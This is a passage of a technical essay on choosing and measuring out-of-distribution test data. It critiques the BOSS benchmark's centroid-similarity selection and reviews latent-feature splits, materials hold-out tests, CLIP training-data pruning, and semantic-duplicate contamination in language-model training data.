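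*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a benchmark based on differences in writing style, topic and vocabulary. BOSS quantified how different two datasets are.

### The selection procedure

For each task, Yuan and colleagues first chose a large, varied training dataset. For sentiment analysis, they used Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They treated one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, and sampled 10,000 reviews of each class for training.

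They then measured how similar every candidate test dataset was to the training dataset. SimCSE, a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, gave each example $x$ an embedding $f(x)$. The average of a dataset's embeddings is its centroid, and the similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their centroids:

$$c_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} f(x), \qquad \text{similarity}(A,B) = 100 \times \frac{c_A \cdot c_B}{\lVert c_A\rVert\,\lVert c_B\rVert}$$

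A score of 100 means the centroids point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The researchers discarded most candidates that were close to the training set or came from the same source. They also avoided using two test datasets from one source.

Finally, they fine-tuned a model on the training dataset, tested it on the candidates and preferred those on which its performance dropped most. They used T5-large, a pretrained language model, for every task except named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The project's code page, *ood nlp*, lists the steps in the same order, with source and size first, then similarity, then performance.

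These are the results for sentiment analysis:

| Candidate | Content | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of the Amazon-trained model (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | no |
| DynaSent | sentences collected to mislead sentiment models | 57.3 | 47.4 | yes |
| Yelp | reviews from Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 | no |
| IMDb | film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | no |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | yes |
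| SemEval | tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | yes |

The three test datasets in BOSS are the ones on which the model had the lowest accuracy, not the ones least similar to the Amazon reviews it was trained on. IMDb is much less similar to those reviews than DynaSent is, but the model got 92.7% of IMDb right and only 47.4% of DynaSent.

### Did similarity predict accuracy?

If low similarity made a dataset harder for the model, accuracy would rise with similarity. Across the six sentiment datasets, their rank correlation is about 0.37. DSC and IMDb have only positive and negative labels, which probably makes them easier than the datasets that also have a neutral class. Without DSC and IMDb, the correlation is −0.2, though four datasets are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

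Most of the disagreement comes from DynaSent. If only DynaSent is left out, the correlation rises to 0.90. Five datasets in random order would produce a value that high about 4% of the time, so similarity may well have predicted accuracy on ordinary sentiment data. But this is a choice made after seeing the results, and the other tasks don't show the same pattern:

| Task | Training dataset | Candidates | Rank correlation, all candidates | Rank correlation without adversarial datasets |
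|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon | 6 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Toxic language detection | Civil Comments | 7 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | 7 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 7 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

The last column leaves out DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI, WANLI and AdvQA, which people or programs built to be difficult for models. Named entity recognition had no such dataset. Even without these datasets, similarity was almost no help in predicting accuracy in three of the five tasks.

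Yuan and colleagues did not apply a single cut-off for similarity. They discarded SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, as too close to MNLI at 47.4, but kept DynaSent at 57.3 in sentiment analysis and CoNLL at 73.8 in named entity recognition. They also kept WANLI (85.2), AdvCivil (95.2) and AdvQA (96.3), which were very close to the training data, because each was built from the training dataset and high similarity was therefore expected. That is a sensible reason to include them in a robustness benchmark, but it means they were not chosen for low similarity.

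### Selecting datasets by the size of the drop

The last step of the procedure selects datasets partly because accuracy fell on them, but the benchmark is supposed to measure how much accuracy falls under a shift. The average score on the chosen datasets will therefore be lower than on dissimilar datasets in general.

In question answering, the candidate dataset least similar to SQuAD was also the least challenging. This was SQuAD Shifts, with a similarity of 42.8. Its creators followed SQuAD's procedure for writing questions, but took passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon as well as Wikipedia. The new passages lowered the SQuAD-trained model's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) by only about four points, from 93.1 on SQuAD to 89.0 on SQuAD Shifts. Yuan and colleagues therefore dropped this dataset and kept three others, on which the model scored between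 37.5 and 63.8.

The same thing happened in natural language inference. BioNLI, which consists of biomedical abstracts, was the candidate furthest from MNLI, with a similarity of 2.3. The model scored 77.6% on it, and the researchers left it out. (BioNLI has two possible labels and MNLI has three, so this score is somewhat flattering.)

Their tables make it possible to compare the model's average score on the chosen datasets with its average on the three least similar candidates:

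| Task | Average score on the three chosen datasets | Average score on the three least similar candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 57.5 | 72.6 |
| Toxic language detection | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| Natural language inference | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| Named entity recognition | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Question answering | 50.8 | 63.4 |

Choosing test datasets by similarity alone would have raised the average score by 5 to 15 points in four of the five tasks. A developer who used BOSS to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose on unfamiliar text would therefore overestimate the loss.

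Choosing datasets with large performance drops is easier to defend when the goal is to compare training methods, because a dataset with no drop leaves no drop for a method to reduce. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, also selected datasets this way. It discusses the datasets it left out because their drops were small, so readers can at least see that some real shifts do little harm. Yuan and colleagues likewise published the scores of the candidates they rejected.

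As with ImageNet-Hard, selecting test data by one model's mistakes also disadvantages that model. If T5-large has weaknesses that other models don't share, those models will look more robust than T5-large on BOSS.

### Distance, difficulty and adversarial construction

Yuan and colleagues measured the source drop, which also includes any difference in difficulty between the datasets. Pokharel and Agrawal report scores that can be used to separate difficulty from distribution shift for NewsQA, one of the question-answering datasets in BOSS. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, and it scored 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.51 on NewsQA. A second copy, fine-tuned on NewsQA, scored 0.66 on NewsQA. The source drop is therefore 35 points (0.86 to 0.51) and the target drop is 15 (0.66 to 0.51). The remaining 20 points of the source drop come from NewsQA being harder. BERT is smaller and older than T5-large, and the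 split may differ for other models.

Another complication is that six of the 15 OOD datasets in BOSS are adversarial or synthetic. No adversarial dataset was available for toxic language detection, so Yuan and colleagues made one, AdvCivil. They took comments from the training source, Civil Comments, and used an attack method that adds typing errors and distracting sentences. Three annotators then removed examples whose label no longer fitted or whose text no longer made sense. The model's accuracy was 87.2% on ordinary Civil Comments and 57.5% on AdvCivil.

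AdvCivil is a perturbation test, in which the topic and source stay the same and the edits explain the fall in accuracy. Accuracy was close to that, at 63.8%, on Implicit Hate, another test dataset for the same task, which consists of tweets that express hatred indirectly. But the failures on the two datasets have little in common, and a developer would need different remedies for them. Li and colleagues treat adversarial robustness and generalisation to new domains as separate lines of research, but an average over BOSS combines them. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless lists BOSS among tests of "natural shifts encountered in the real world", and in the same passage describes DynaSent as adversarial.

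### How a centroid can mislead

A centroid can be a poor summary of a varied dataset. Suppose half the training examples are camera reviews with the embedding (1, 0) and half are reviews of novels with the embedding (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and no training example lies near it.

If all the examples in a test dataset lie at (0.71, 0.71), their centroid points in the same direction as the training centroid. The similarity is then 1 (100 on the BOSS scale), even though the model has never trained on anything nearby. A test dataset of camera reviews, all at (1, 0), has a similarity of only 0.71, even though the training data include examples at that exact point. An evaluator who relied on centroids would therefore discard the first dataset as too close to the training data and keep the camera reviews as OOD.

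Randorithms' blog post *Why is it Okay to Average Embeddings?* (2020) states that two collections should have similar averages if and only if they share many similar embeddings. This condition fails here, and it can also fail for real datasets. For example, the Amazon training data cover 29 product categories, so a test set of Amazon book reviews could have a lower similarity to them than DSC, which covers 24 categories, even if the training data contained thousands of book reviews.

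The algebra shows where the problem comes from. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine between two centroids is

$$\cos(c_A, c_B) = \frac{\bar{s}_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar{s}_{AA}\,\bar{s}_{BB}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{AB}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs with one example from each dataset. $\bar{s}_{AA}$ and $\bar{s}_{BB}$ are the averages over all pairs within one dataset, including each example paired with itself. A more varied dataset has a smaller within-dataset average, and dividing by a smaller number raises the score. In the example, $\bar{s}_{AA}$ is 0.5 for the training data. The test set at (0.71, 0.71) has an average similarity of 0.71 to the training examples, so its score is $0.71/\sqrt{0.5} = 1$.

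Dropping the denominator leaves the average over all pairs, which is the cosine measure that Pokharel and Agrawal used. This average still puts the two datasets in the wrong order, giving 0.71 for the unfamiliar dataset and 0.5 for the camera reviews.

Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the points of one dataset would have to travel to form the other, puts the two test datasets in the right order, but only narrowly. The unfamiliar dataset is 0.77 from the training data, and the camera reviews are 0.71 from it. The gap is small because the absence of novels from the camera reviews increases their Wasserstein distance, even though it doesn't make them less familiar. The distance from each test example to its nearest training example separates the two cases clearly, since it is zero for every camera review. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang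 and colleagues, 2024) used this measure for images.

### What embedding similarity measures

A dataset's similarity score depends on which part of each example the evaluator embeds. In question answering, Yuan and colleagues embedded only the passages, so AdvQA's similarity of 96.3 shows that its passages are much like SQuAD's. The embeddings did not include AdvQA's questions, which people wrote to defeat trained models. In natural language inference, the researchers embedded only the premise of each pair, not the hypothesis, which is the statement the model has to compare with the premise.

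The results for natural language inference also suggest that length affects the score. MNLI premises have 19 words on average.

| Candidate | Average premise length (words) | Similarity to MNLI | Accuracy of the MNLI-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| CB | 56 | 68.1 | 63.4 |
| SNLI | 14 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| DocNLI | 385 | 34.9 | 75.7 |
| ANLI | 54 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| ContractNLI | 1,709 | 3.6 | 37.1 |
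| BioNLI | 218 | 2.3 | 77.6 |

Datasets with premises closer in length to MNLI's (by ratio) tend to have higher embedding similarity, with a rank correlation of about 0.68. The embedding model's training is a plausible explanation. The researchers used the unsupervised version of SimCSE for this task because the supervised version had trained on natural language inference data. The unsupervised version learns by matching two slightly different encodings of the same sentence. *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) notes that the two members of a matching pair therefore always have the same length, so the model could learn to treat equal length as a sign of equal meaning.

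Length can't fully explain the scores, since CB and ANLI have very different scores but premises of almost the same length. The long premises also differ in subject, because they are legal contracts or biomedical abstracts. The encoder behind this version of SimCSE accepts at most 512 tokens, so unless the researchers embedded the contracts in pieces, the score for ContractNLI reflects less than a third of a typical contract.

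Sentence structure can have a similar effect. *OssCSE* (2023) found that unsupervised sentence embeddings are biased towards surface structure, so two sentences with the same structure can end up too close together even if their meanings differ.

Embedding similarity may barely reflect the property that matters most to the task. *SentiCSE* (2024) points out that similarity in meaning differs greatly from similarity in sentiment. Two reviews of the same restaurant can be close in subject but have opposite labels. Averaging the embeddings probably weakens the sentiment signal further. When a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, much of the difference between them cancels out, and the centroid mostly reflects the reviews' subject and style.

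*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes semantic shift, which changes features strongly related to the label, from background shift, which changes other features. A single cosine similarity score combines both kinds of shift.

To measure an image's distance from the training data separately in subject and in style, Long and colleagues trained a matrix that rotates CLIP embeddings so that half of the resulting numbers represent the subject and the other half the style. They trained it on short texts, because it is easy to change "photo" to "sketch" in a description without changing the subject. CLIP gives images and texts comparable embeddings, so the same matrix works on images. They used the two distances to test OOD detectors, most of which responded strongly to unfamiliar subjects and only weakly to unfamiliar styles. In a robustness test the classes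 usually stay the same, so the distance in style would be more useful.

Another option is to state in words which property to compare. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) prompts a language model to pick a dataset's OOD classes by theme, either similar to the remaining classes or as dissimilar as possible. The model's choices may be unreliable, but readers at least know that it was asked to compare themes.

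### Similarity in both directions

Centroid similarity is symmetric, but the change in performance between SQuAD and NewsQA depends on which one the model was trained on. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiments, the model trained on SQuAD lost 35 points when tested on NewsQA, while the model trained on NewsQA gained 11 points when tested on SQuAD, from 0.66 to 0.77. No symmetric measure can predict both results. Such a measure might still predict the target drop, which removes the difference in difficulty by comparing both models on the same test set. On SQuAD, the NewsQA-trained model scored 9 points below the SQuAD-trained one, and on NewsQA, the SQuAD-trained model scored 15 points below the NewsQA-trained one.

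The correlations that favoured Wasserstein distance in these experiments also support similarity measures less than they seem to. Each is based on only three test sets, one of which came from the training dataset itself. That test set will usually be both the closest to the training data and the one with the highest score. If so, the correlation is positive whatever the order of the other two. The result mainly shows that the measure distinguishes the training dataset from other datasets, which is not enough for an evaluator choosing among OOD candidates.

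Wasserstein distance may have done best because of the embeddings used rather than its formula. Pokharel and Agrawal calculated it from Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings, but they calculated cosine similarity from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

### Distance from which training data?

BOSS scores each test dataset by its similarity to the fine-tuning dataset, so the scores apply only to models fine-tuned on that dataset. Yuan and colleagues also tested larger language models on BOSS, including LLaMA-7B and two GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI, by prompting them with instructions or worked examples. Small fine-tuned models did much better than the larger models on the in-distribution test data, but the larger models did better on the out-of-distribution data when the prompt included examples.

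That comparison used models from early 2023. Its results are hard to interpret as a difference in robustness because the larger models may have been pretrained on text similar to the test data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states as an assumption that its test datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

### Changes in the correct answer

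Any measure that compares only inputs depends on $P(x)$ in the two datasets, so it cannot detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$. If two datasets contained the same reviews with opposite label codes, as the SST2 results of Pokharel and Agrawal suggest can happen, the distance between them would be zero, but a model that was 90% accurate on one would be only 10% accurate on the other.

Changing the relation between inputs and labels can reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar inputs do. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), researchers built several shifts from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Accuracy fell by 10.26% on average when they changed the distribution of the images and by 71.41% when they changed the relation between image and label. They deliberately made both shifts extreme, so these figures don't indicate typical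 losses.

A subtler change, in what "neutral" means, may have affected the sentiment results in BOSS. In the Amazon data, it means three stars, and many three-star reviews mix praise with complaints, whereas a neutral tweet often contains no opinion. The Amazon-trained model did well on Yelp, where neutral also means three stars, and on DSC and IMDb, which have no neutral class. Its three lowest scores were on SST, SemEval and DynaSent, whose neutral labels don't come from star ratings. For SST, for example, Yuan and colleagues used the middle fifth of a sentiment scale.

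All three datasets selected for sentiment analysis define one of the classes differently from the training data. They also consist of tweets or single sentences, which are much shorter than most reviews, so the labels are only one possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. Accuracy for each class would help to decide between these explanations. If the definition of "neutral" is the cause, most of the errors should involve neutral examples. A more direct check is to have the same annotators relabel samples of the training and test data under one set of instructions, and see how much of the drop remains.

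## Splitting or pruning one dataset by distance and coverage

Datasets from different sources often differ in how people collected and labelled the examples, so a low score on a new dataset may have little to do with unfamiliar text. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by splitting a single dataset so that the training and test examples lie in different parts of a representation space but share a source and labelling instructions. The evaluator needs no new labels and can compare the result with the score from a random split of the same dataset.

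The evaluator can also keep the test set fixed, remove the training examples that resemble it, and retrain the model. Because the test examples stay the same, their difficulty can't explain a change in the score.

### Holding out a region of representation space

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, re-split two datasets for hate speech detection. One has 22,317 Reddit comments with the labels hateful and not hateful. The other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab with the labels hateful, offensive and normal. Their hardest split, Closest-Split, takes five steps:

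1. Set aside 10% of the data as an independent test set.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the task and record its representation of each remaining post.
3. Group the posts into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 3 to 50.
4. Find the cluster whose centroid is farthest from the others by cosine similarity. Move it to the test set with its nearest neighbours until the test set is large enough, keeping the class proportions the same as in the training set.
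5. Train new models on the remaining posts and test them on the held-out ones.

A centroid works better here than in a comparison of whole datasets, because a cluster is much less varied than a dataset.

The researchers used four related models: BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, and HateBERT, which had extra pretraining on abusive Reddit comments. On random splits of the Reddit data, all four had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 82 for the hateful class. On Closest-Split, most scores were between 0 and 25. Since 23.5% of the comments are hateful, a program that labeled every comment hateful would score 38.

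On HateXplain, the average F1 over the three classes was between 60 and 66 with random splits. It fell by about 36 points on Closest-Split, to the level of random guessing or below. A second type of split ignored where the clusters lay and chose them only to get the right number of examples from each class. Scores fell less on these splits, and on the Reddit data they varied more between clusterings.

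The splits were not as hard when Züfle and colleagues clustered the Reddit comments with pretrained models that they had not fine-tuned for hate speech. A split made with one fine-tuned model was also hard for the other three, though usually a little less so. The splits might not be as hard for models with a different design or different pretraining.

### Why were the held-out posts hard?

The training data were good enough for ordinary posts. When Züfle and colleagues tested the HateXplain models on the independent posts, the models did about as well as those trained on random splits. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the training set had lost something essential and the models never learned the task.

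This check can't show whether the models could have handled the held-out region if they had trained on it, because only about a tenth of the independent posts should come from that region. Even a 36-point loss there would lower the overall score by about 4 points. An evaluator could find out, and measure the target drop, by splitting the held-out posts in half, adding one half to the training data and testing on the other.

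Another result suggests that the target drop may be small. Models trained on Closest-Split usually had validation accuracy about 5 points higher than those trained on random splits. BERT's validation accuracy was 67.7% on random splits of HateXplain. If accuracy on posts outside the region is 5 points higher, at 72.7%, accuracy on the region itself has to be about 23% to produce that average. This crude estimate suggests that the held-out posts are hard even for a model that has trained on others like them.

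One reason is the position of the held-out posts. In a two-dimensional map of RoBERTa's representations, they formed a pocket between the normal and hateful posts that contained all three classes. Posts near the boundary between classes are ambiguous to a classifier, and some may have doubtful labels. F1 in this split was 47.0 for hateful posts, 38.3 for normal posts and 11.9 for offensive posts. Most of the offensive posts lay in another part of the map. The split therefore changes two things at once, because the test posts are both far from most of the training data and close to a decision boundary.

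Züfle and colleagues looked for simpler explanations by correlating the drop in F1 with measurable properties of each split:

| Property | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test posts | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Length of test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Number of rare words in the test posts | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Number of hate-keyword categories under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |

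Asterisks mark correlations with a p-value below 0.05. The researchers concluded that no property clearly explained the drops on both datasets. Missing keyword categories correlated with the drop on both, but they account for only about 22% of the variation on Reddit and 10% on HateXplain. Holding out posts by keyword would therefore produce a different and probably easier test.

The researchers advise against using these splits to estimate performance in real use. They expect random splits to overestimate it and their own splits to underestimate it.

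### Leaving out one kind of material

Scientific datasets have natural groups to hold out, such as all materials that contain a given element. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 such tests from three databases. They left out an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry, trained on everything else, and predicted properties of the materials left out. The main property was formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

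They scored predictions with the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for material $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average true value in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts $\bar{y}$ scores 0.

On the Materials Project database, the best model, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left one element out of the training data. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. These results surprised the researchers because the training data contained no examples of how the missing element bonds with others.

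A threshold of 0.95 is fairly lenient, however. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on a random split, which leaves 0.4% of the variance unexplained, while a score of 0.95 leaves 5%. If the energies in the two test sets are equally spread out, ALIGNN could therefore pass this test with a typical error on the new element about 3.5 times as large as on the random split.

The models did so well because most of them, including ALIGNN and the tree-based models, describe each atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. A missing element's properties fall among those of familiar elements, so the models can interpolate. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, represents each element only by a token for its symbol. It was accurate on random splits but did worst in most of the tests that left out an element.

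Crystal symmetry was an even weaker criterion for choosing unfamiliar materials. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test that left out a space group (a detailed class of crystal symmetry). A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry class while barely changing its structure, so the training data still contained near-copies of the test materials.

The clearest failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Even there, predictions with a low $R^2$ could still be useful. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so it could rank those compounds fairly well. A simple linear correction might remove much of the error.

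### Measuring coverage

To explain why some tests were easy and others hard, Li and colleagues measured coverage: how far the training data fill the region of representation space in which the test data lie. They took the model's representations of the materials and used UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, to reduce them to two dimensions. They then estimated the density of training data around each test point $z$:

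$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(z-z_i)$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the training points and $K$ is a Gaussian function, so training points near $z$ add a lot to the density and distant ones add almost nothing. The researchers counted a test point as covered if the density was above 0.001. Unlike a dataset's centroid, this measure scores each test example separately and allows the training data to have several clusters.

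| Materials held out | Database | Covered by the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | much lower $R^2$ on the rest |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | $R^2$ above 0.9 on covered materials, near 0 on the rest |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | $R^2$ of 0.8 on covered materials |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | lower error than on ordinary test data |

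Coverage therefore identified materials that the models predicted badly within an easy test, and materials that they predicted well within a hard test. The last row covers materials with five or more elements. Other researchers had presented success on these materials as an ability that emerges in large models, but most of them lay in regions that simpler materials already covered.

Coverage is related to accuracy only on average. In the test that left out the fifth row of the periodic table, average error fell as density rose, but individual materials with similar densities could have very different errors.

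The threshold of 0.001 also has no meaning outside this procedure, because density depends on the map's scale, the width of the Gaussian and UMAP's settings. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two inevitably distorts some distances. For the neural networks, the map is built from representations learned by the model that makes the predictions, so another model may have different gaps. Evaluators should check whether the same examples stay uncovered when they change these choices.

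Comparing $R^2$ between covered and uncovered materials is also a problem because $R^2$ depends on how much the true values vary. With the same typical error of 0.2, $R^2$ is 0.96 for a group whose energies have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.75 for a group with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average error should therefore appear beside $R^2$.

### When more training data don't help

Li and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of different sizes. More training data steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements, as it did on ordinary test data, but it helped little or made the predictions worse on poorly covered materials.

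When a model was trained on materials from the OQMD database that contained no hydrogen, its average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set grew from about 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials. The errors were centred near zero with the smaller training set, but the model increasingly overestimated the compounds' energies with more data because it was learning patterns that hold for other elements but not for hydrogen.

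Training for longer had a similar effect. When the training data contained no fluorine, XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, even though its error on ordinary test data kept falling. Using ordinary test data to decide when to stop would therefore mean stopping too late for fluorine. These results come from training data that leave out one element, so they don't rule out that more varied data, including some fluorine compounds, would help.

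### Pruning the training data

The image-and-text model CLIP does well on sketches and other unusual images that defeat models trained on ImageNet photographs. But its training data come from the web and may include many similar images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation on LAION, an open collection of images with captions. For each test image $t$ and training set $D$, they found the similarity of the closest training image in the embedding space of another CLIP model:

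$$s_D(t) = \max_{x \in D}\ \cos\big(f(t), f(x)\big)$$

CLIP was correct on 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and on up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in the training data. But sketches with no close match might also be harder to recognise, so this correlation doesn't establish that similarity to the training data caused the higher accuracy.

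The researchers therefore removed training images and trained new models from scratch. They started with about 200 million images and removed 50, 100 or 150 million, beginning with those most similar to the test set, those least similar to it, or a random selection. Random removal was needed as a control because a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first. When they removed the least similar images first, accuracy hardly changed until only 100 million images remained.

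Removing that many images also takes out a lot of general material. For a more precise test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added the ImageNet training photographs to LAION and removed only those LAION images that were closer to some test image than any ImageNet photograph was. Afterwards, the nearest training image to each test image was no closer than it would be for a model trained on ImageNet alone. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent:

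| Images removed because they resemble | Number removed | Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs would be expected to classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 percentage points, and removing the most similar training images reduced it by only 5.4 points, or 15%. The researchers concluded that high similarity to the test set is not the main reason for CLIP's success. They did not claim to have measured CLIP's performance on a style it had never seen.

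### Removing a whole style

Pruning around individual test images can leave the test set's style in the training data. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the method removes very similar sketches of dogs but may keep sketches of cats. CLIP could learn what sketches look like from those and combine this with what it learns about dogs from photographs.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, tested this possibility a year later. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (including sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on these labels and sorted the whole collection with the classifiers. At least 7.9% of LAION consisted of renditions before the earlier pruning and at least 6.4% afterwards. Given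 the sizes of the two collections, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the classifiers could identify with confidence.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier identified as natural, and compared it with models trained on equally large collections that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
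|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on natural images was slightly better than the random-sample model on natural images, so its training data were not poor in general. On renditions, it was less than half as accurate. The models in the second and third rows did about as well on renditions as on natural images, which suggests renditions were not much harder to recognise once training had included that style. Most of the first model's drop therefore comes from failure to transfer from natural images to renditions.

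The 17.8% could still be a little too high. The researchers set the natural-image classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were natural. At that rate, around a million of the 57 million training images would not be natural, and some of those might be renditions.

The two experiments led to different conclusions about CLIP because they removed different things. The pruning experiment shows that CLIP does not depend mainly on close matches to individual test images, while the experiment with natural images shows that it depends heavily on examples of the same style. An evaluator who prunes by nearest-neighbour similarity and then calls the test set out-of-distribution would miss this dependence. Sorting by a property worked better here, but people must be able to define and label that property, which the researchers expect to be harder for some other shifts.

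### Near-duplicates in language-model training data

Developers of language models usually search their training data for strings that match test questions, which misses questions that have the same solution but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these questions semantic duplicates. They searched for them in all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and in a 1% sample of its pretraining data.

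An embedding search found training examples similar to each test question, and a language model classified them as duplicates or not. All the questions in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competitive programming problems in the CodeForces test set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates found this way.

Only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. An evaluator who removed everything above that threshold would delete many harmless examples and miss duplicates below it. It is better to use embeddings to find candidate pairs and then judge each pair by its content.

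Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by adding them to the training data instead of pruning them. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% both on those questions and on the other half, for which the model had seen no duplicates. So removing the duplicates of one test question is not enough if duplicates of other questions from the same benchmark remain, just as removing sketches of dogs was not enough while sketches of cats remained.

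In a more realistic experiment, they replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with duplicates of half the MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than copies trained without duplicates. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the copy trained without duplicates dropped from 57.4% to 51.0% accuracy between the fifth and tenth passes.

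They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training examples most similar to each benchmark, and its scores did not improve meaningfully. They took this as evidence that similarity of topic isn't enough to raise scores. That evidence is limited because the closest examples for MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a problem of the same kind. For MBPP, accuracy on the unseen half was 53.6% after training on duplicates and 48.8% after training on similar examples, but each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

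Removing similar training examples does not always lower performance. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) generated examples to teach language models to use unfamiliar programming libraries, then compared removing the examples most similar to the benchmark with removing examples at random. The two gave nearly identical performance at every training set size, so the improvement from training did not rely heavily on close matches to the test questions. But the remaining examples still taught the same libraries, so this test leaves the same gap as pruning around individual images.

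### Splits by likelihood and by new combinations

Some researchers split datasets by Wasserstein distance, but Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, split them by likelihood. They scored each example with a pretrained language model, then put low-probability examples in the test set and more likely ones in the training set. Compared with random splits, error rates rose by 59% on SPIDER (turning questions into database queries), 93% on SNLI (natural language inference) and 33% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). These are relative increases, so a 93% rise would turn an error rate of 10% into 19.3%.

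A text with a low likelihood has rare wording, but it is not necessarily far from the training data. Length can also distort a split by likelihood. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so longer texts usually have lower probabilities. Unless evaluators adjust for length, they will partly be testing on longer inputs.

Compound-divergence splits, which Daniel Keysers and colleagues introduced in 2019, keep the frequencies of individual words and rules similar in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible. A model might see "Who directed" and "produced Inception" in training, then have to answer "Who directed Inception?" A failure is then less likely to come from an unfamiliar word.

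Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, made the amount of change adjustable. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, and tested them on new sequences. If $P_j(i)$ is the frequency of function $i$ at position $j$, the shift over sequences of $k$ functions is

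$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P^{\text{test}}_j(i)\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{test}}_j(i)}{P^{\text{train}}_j(i)}$$

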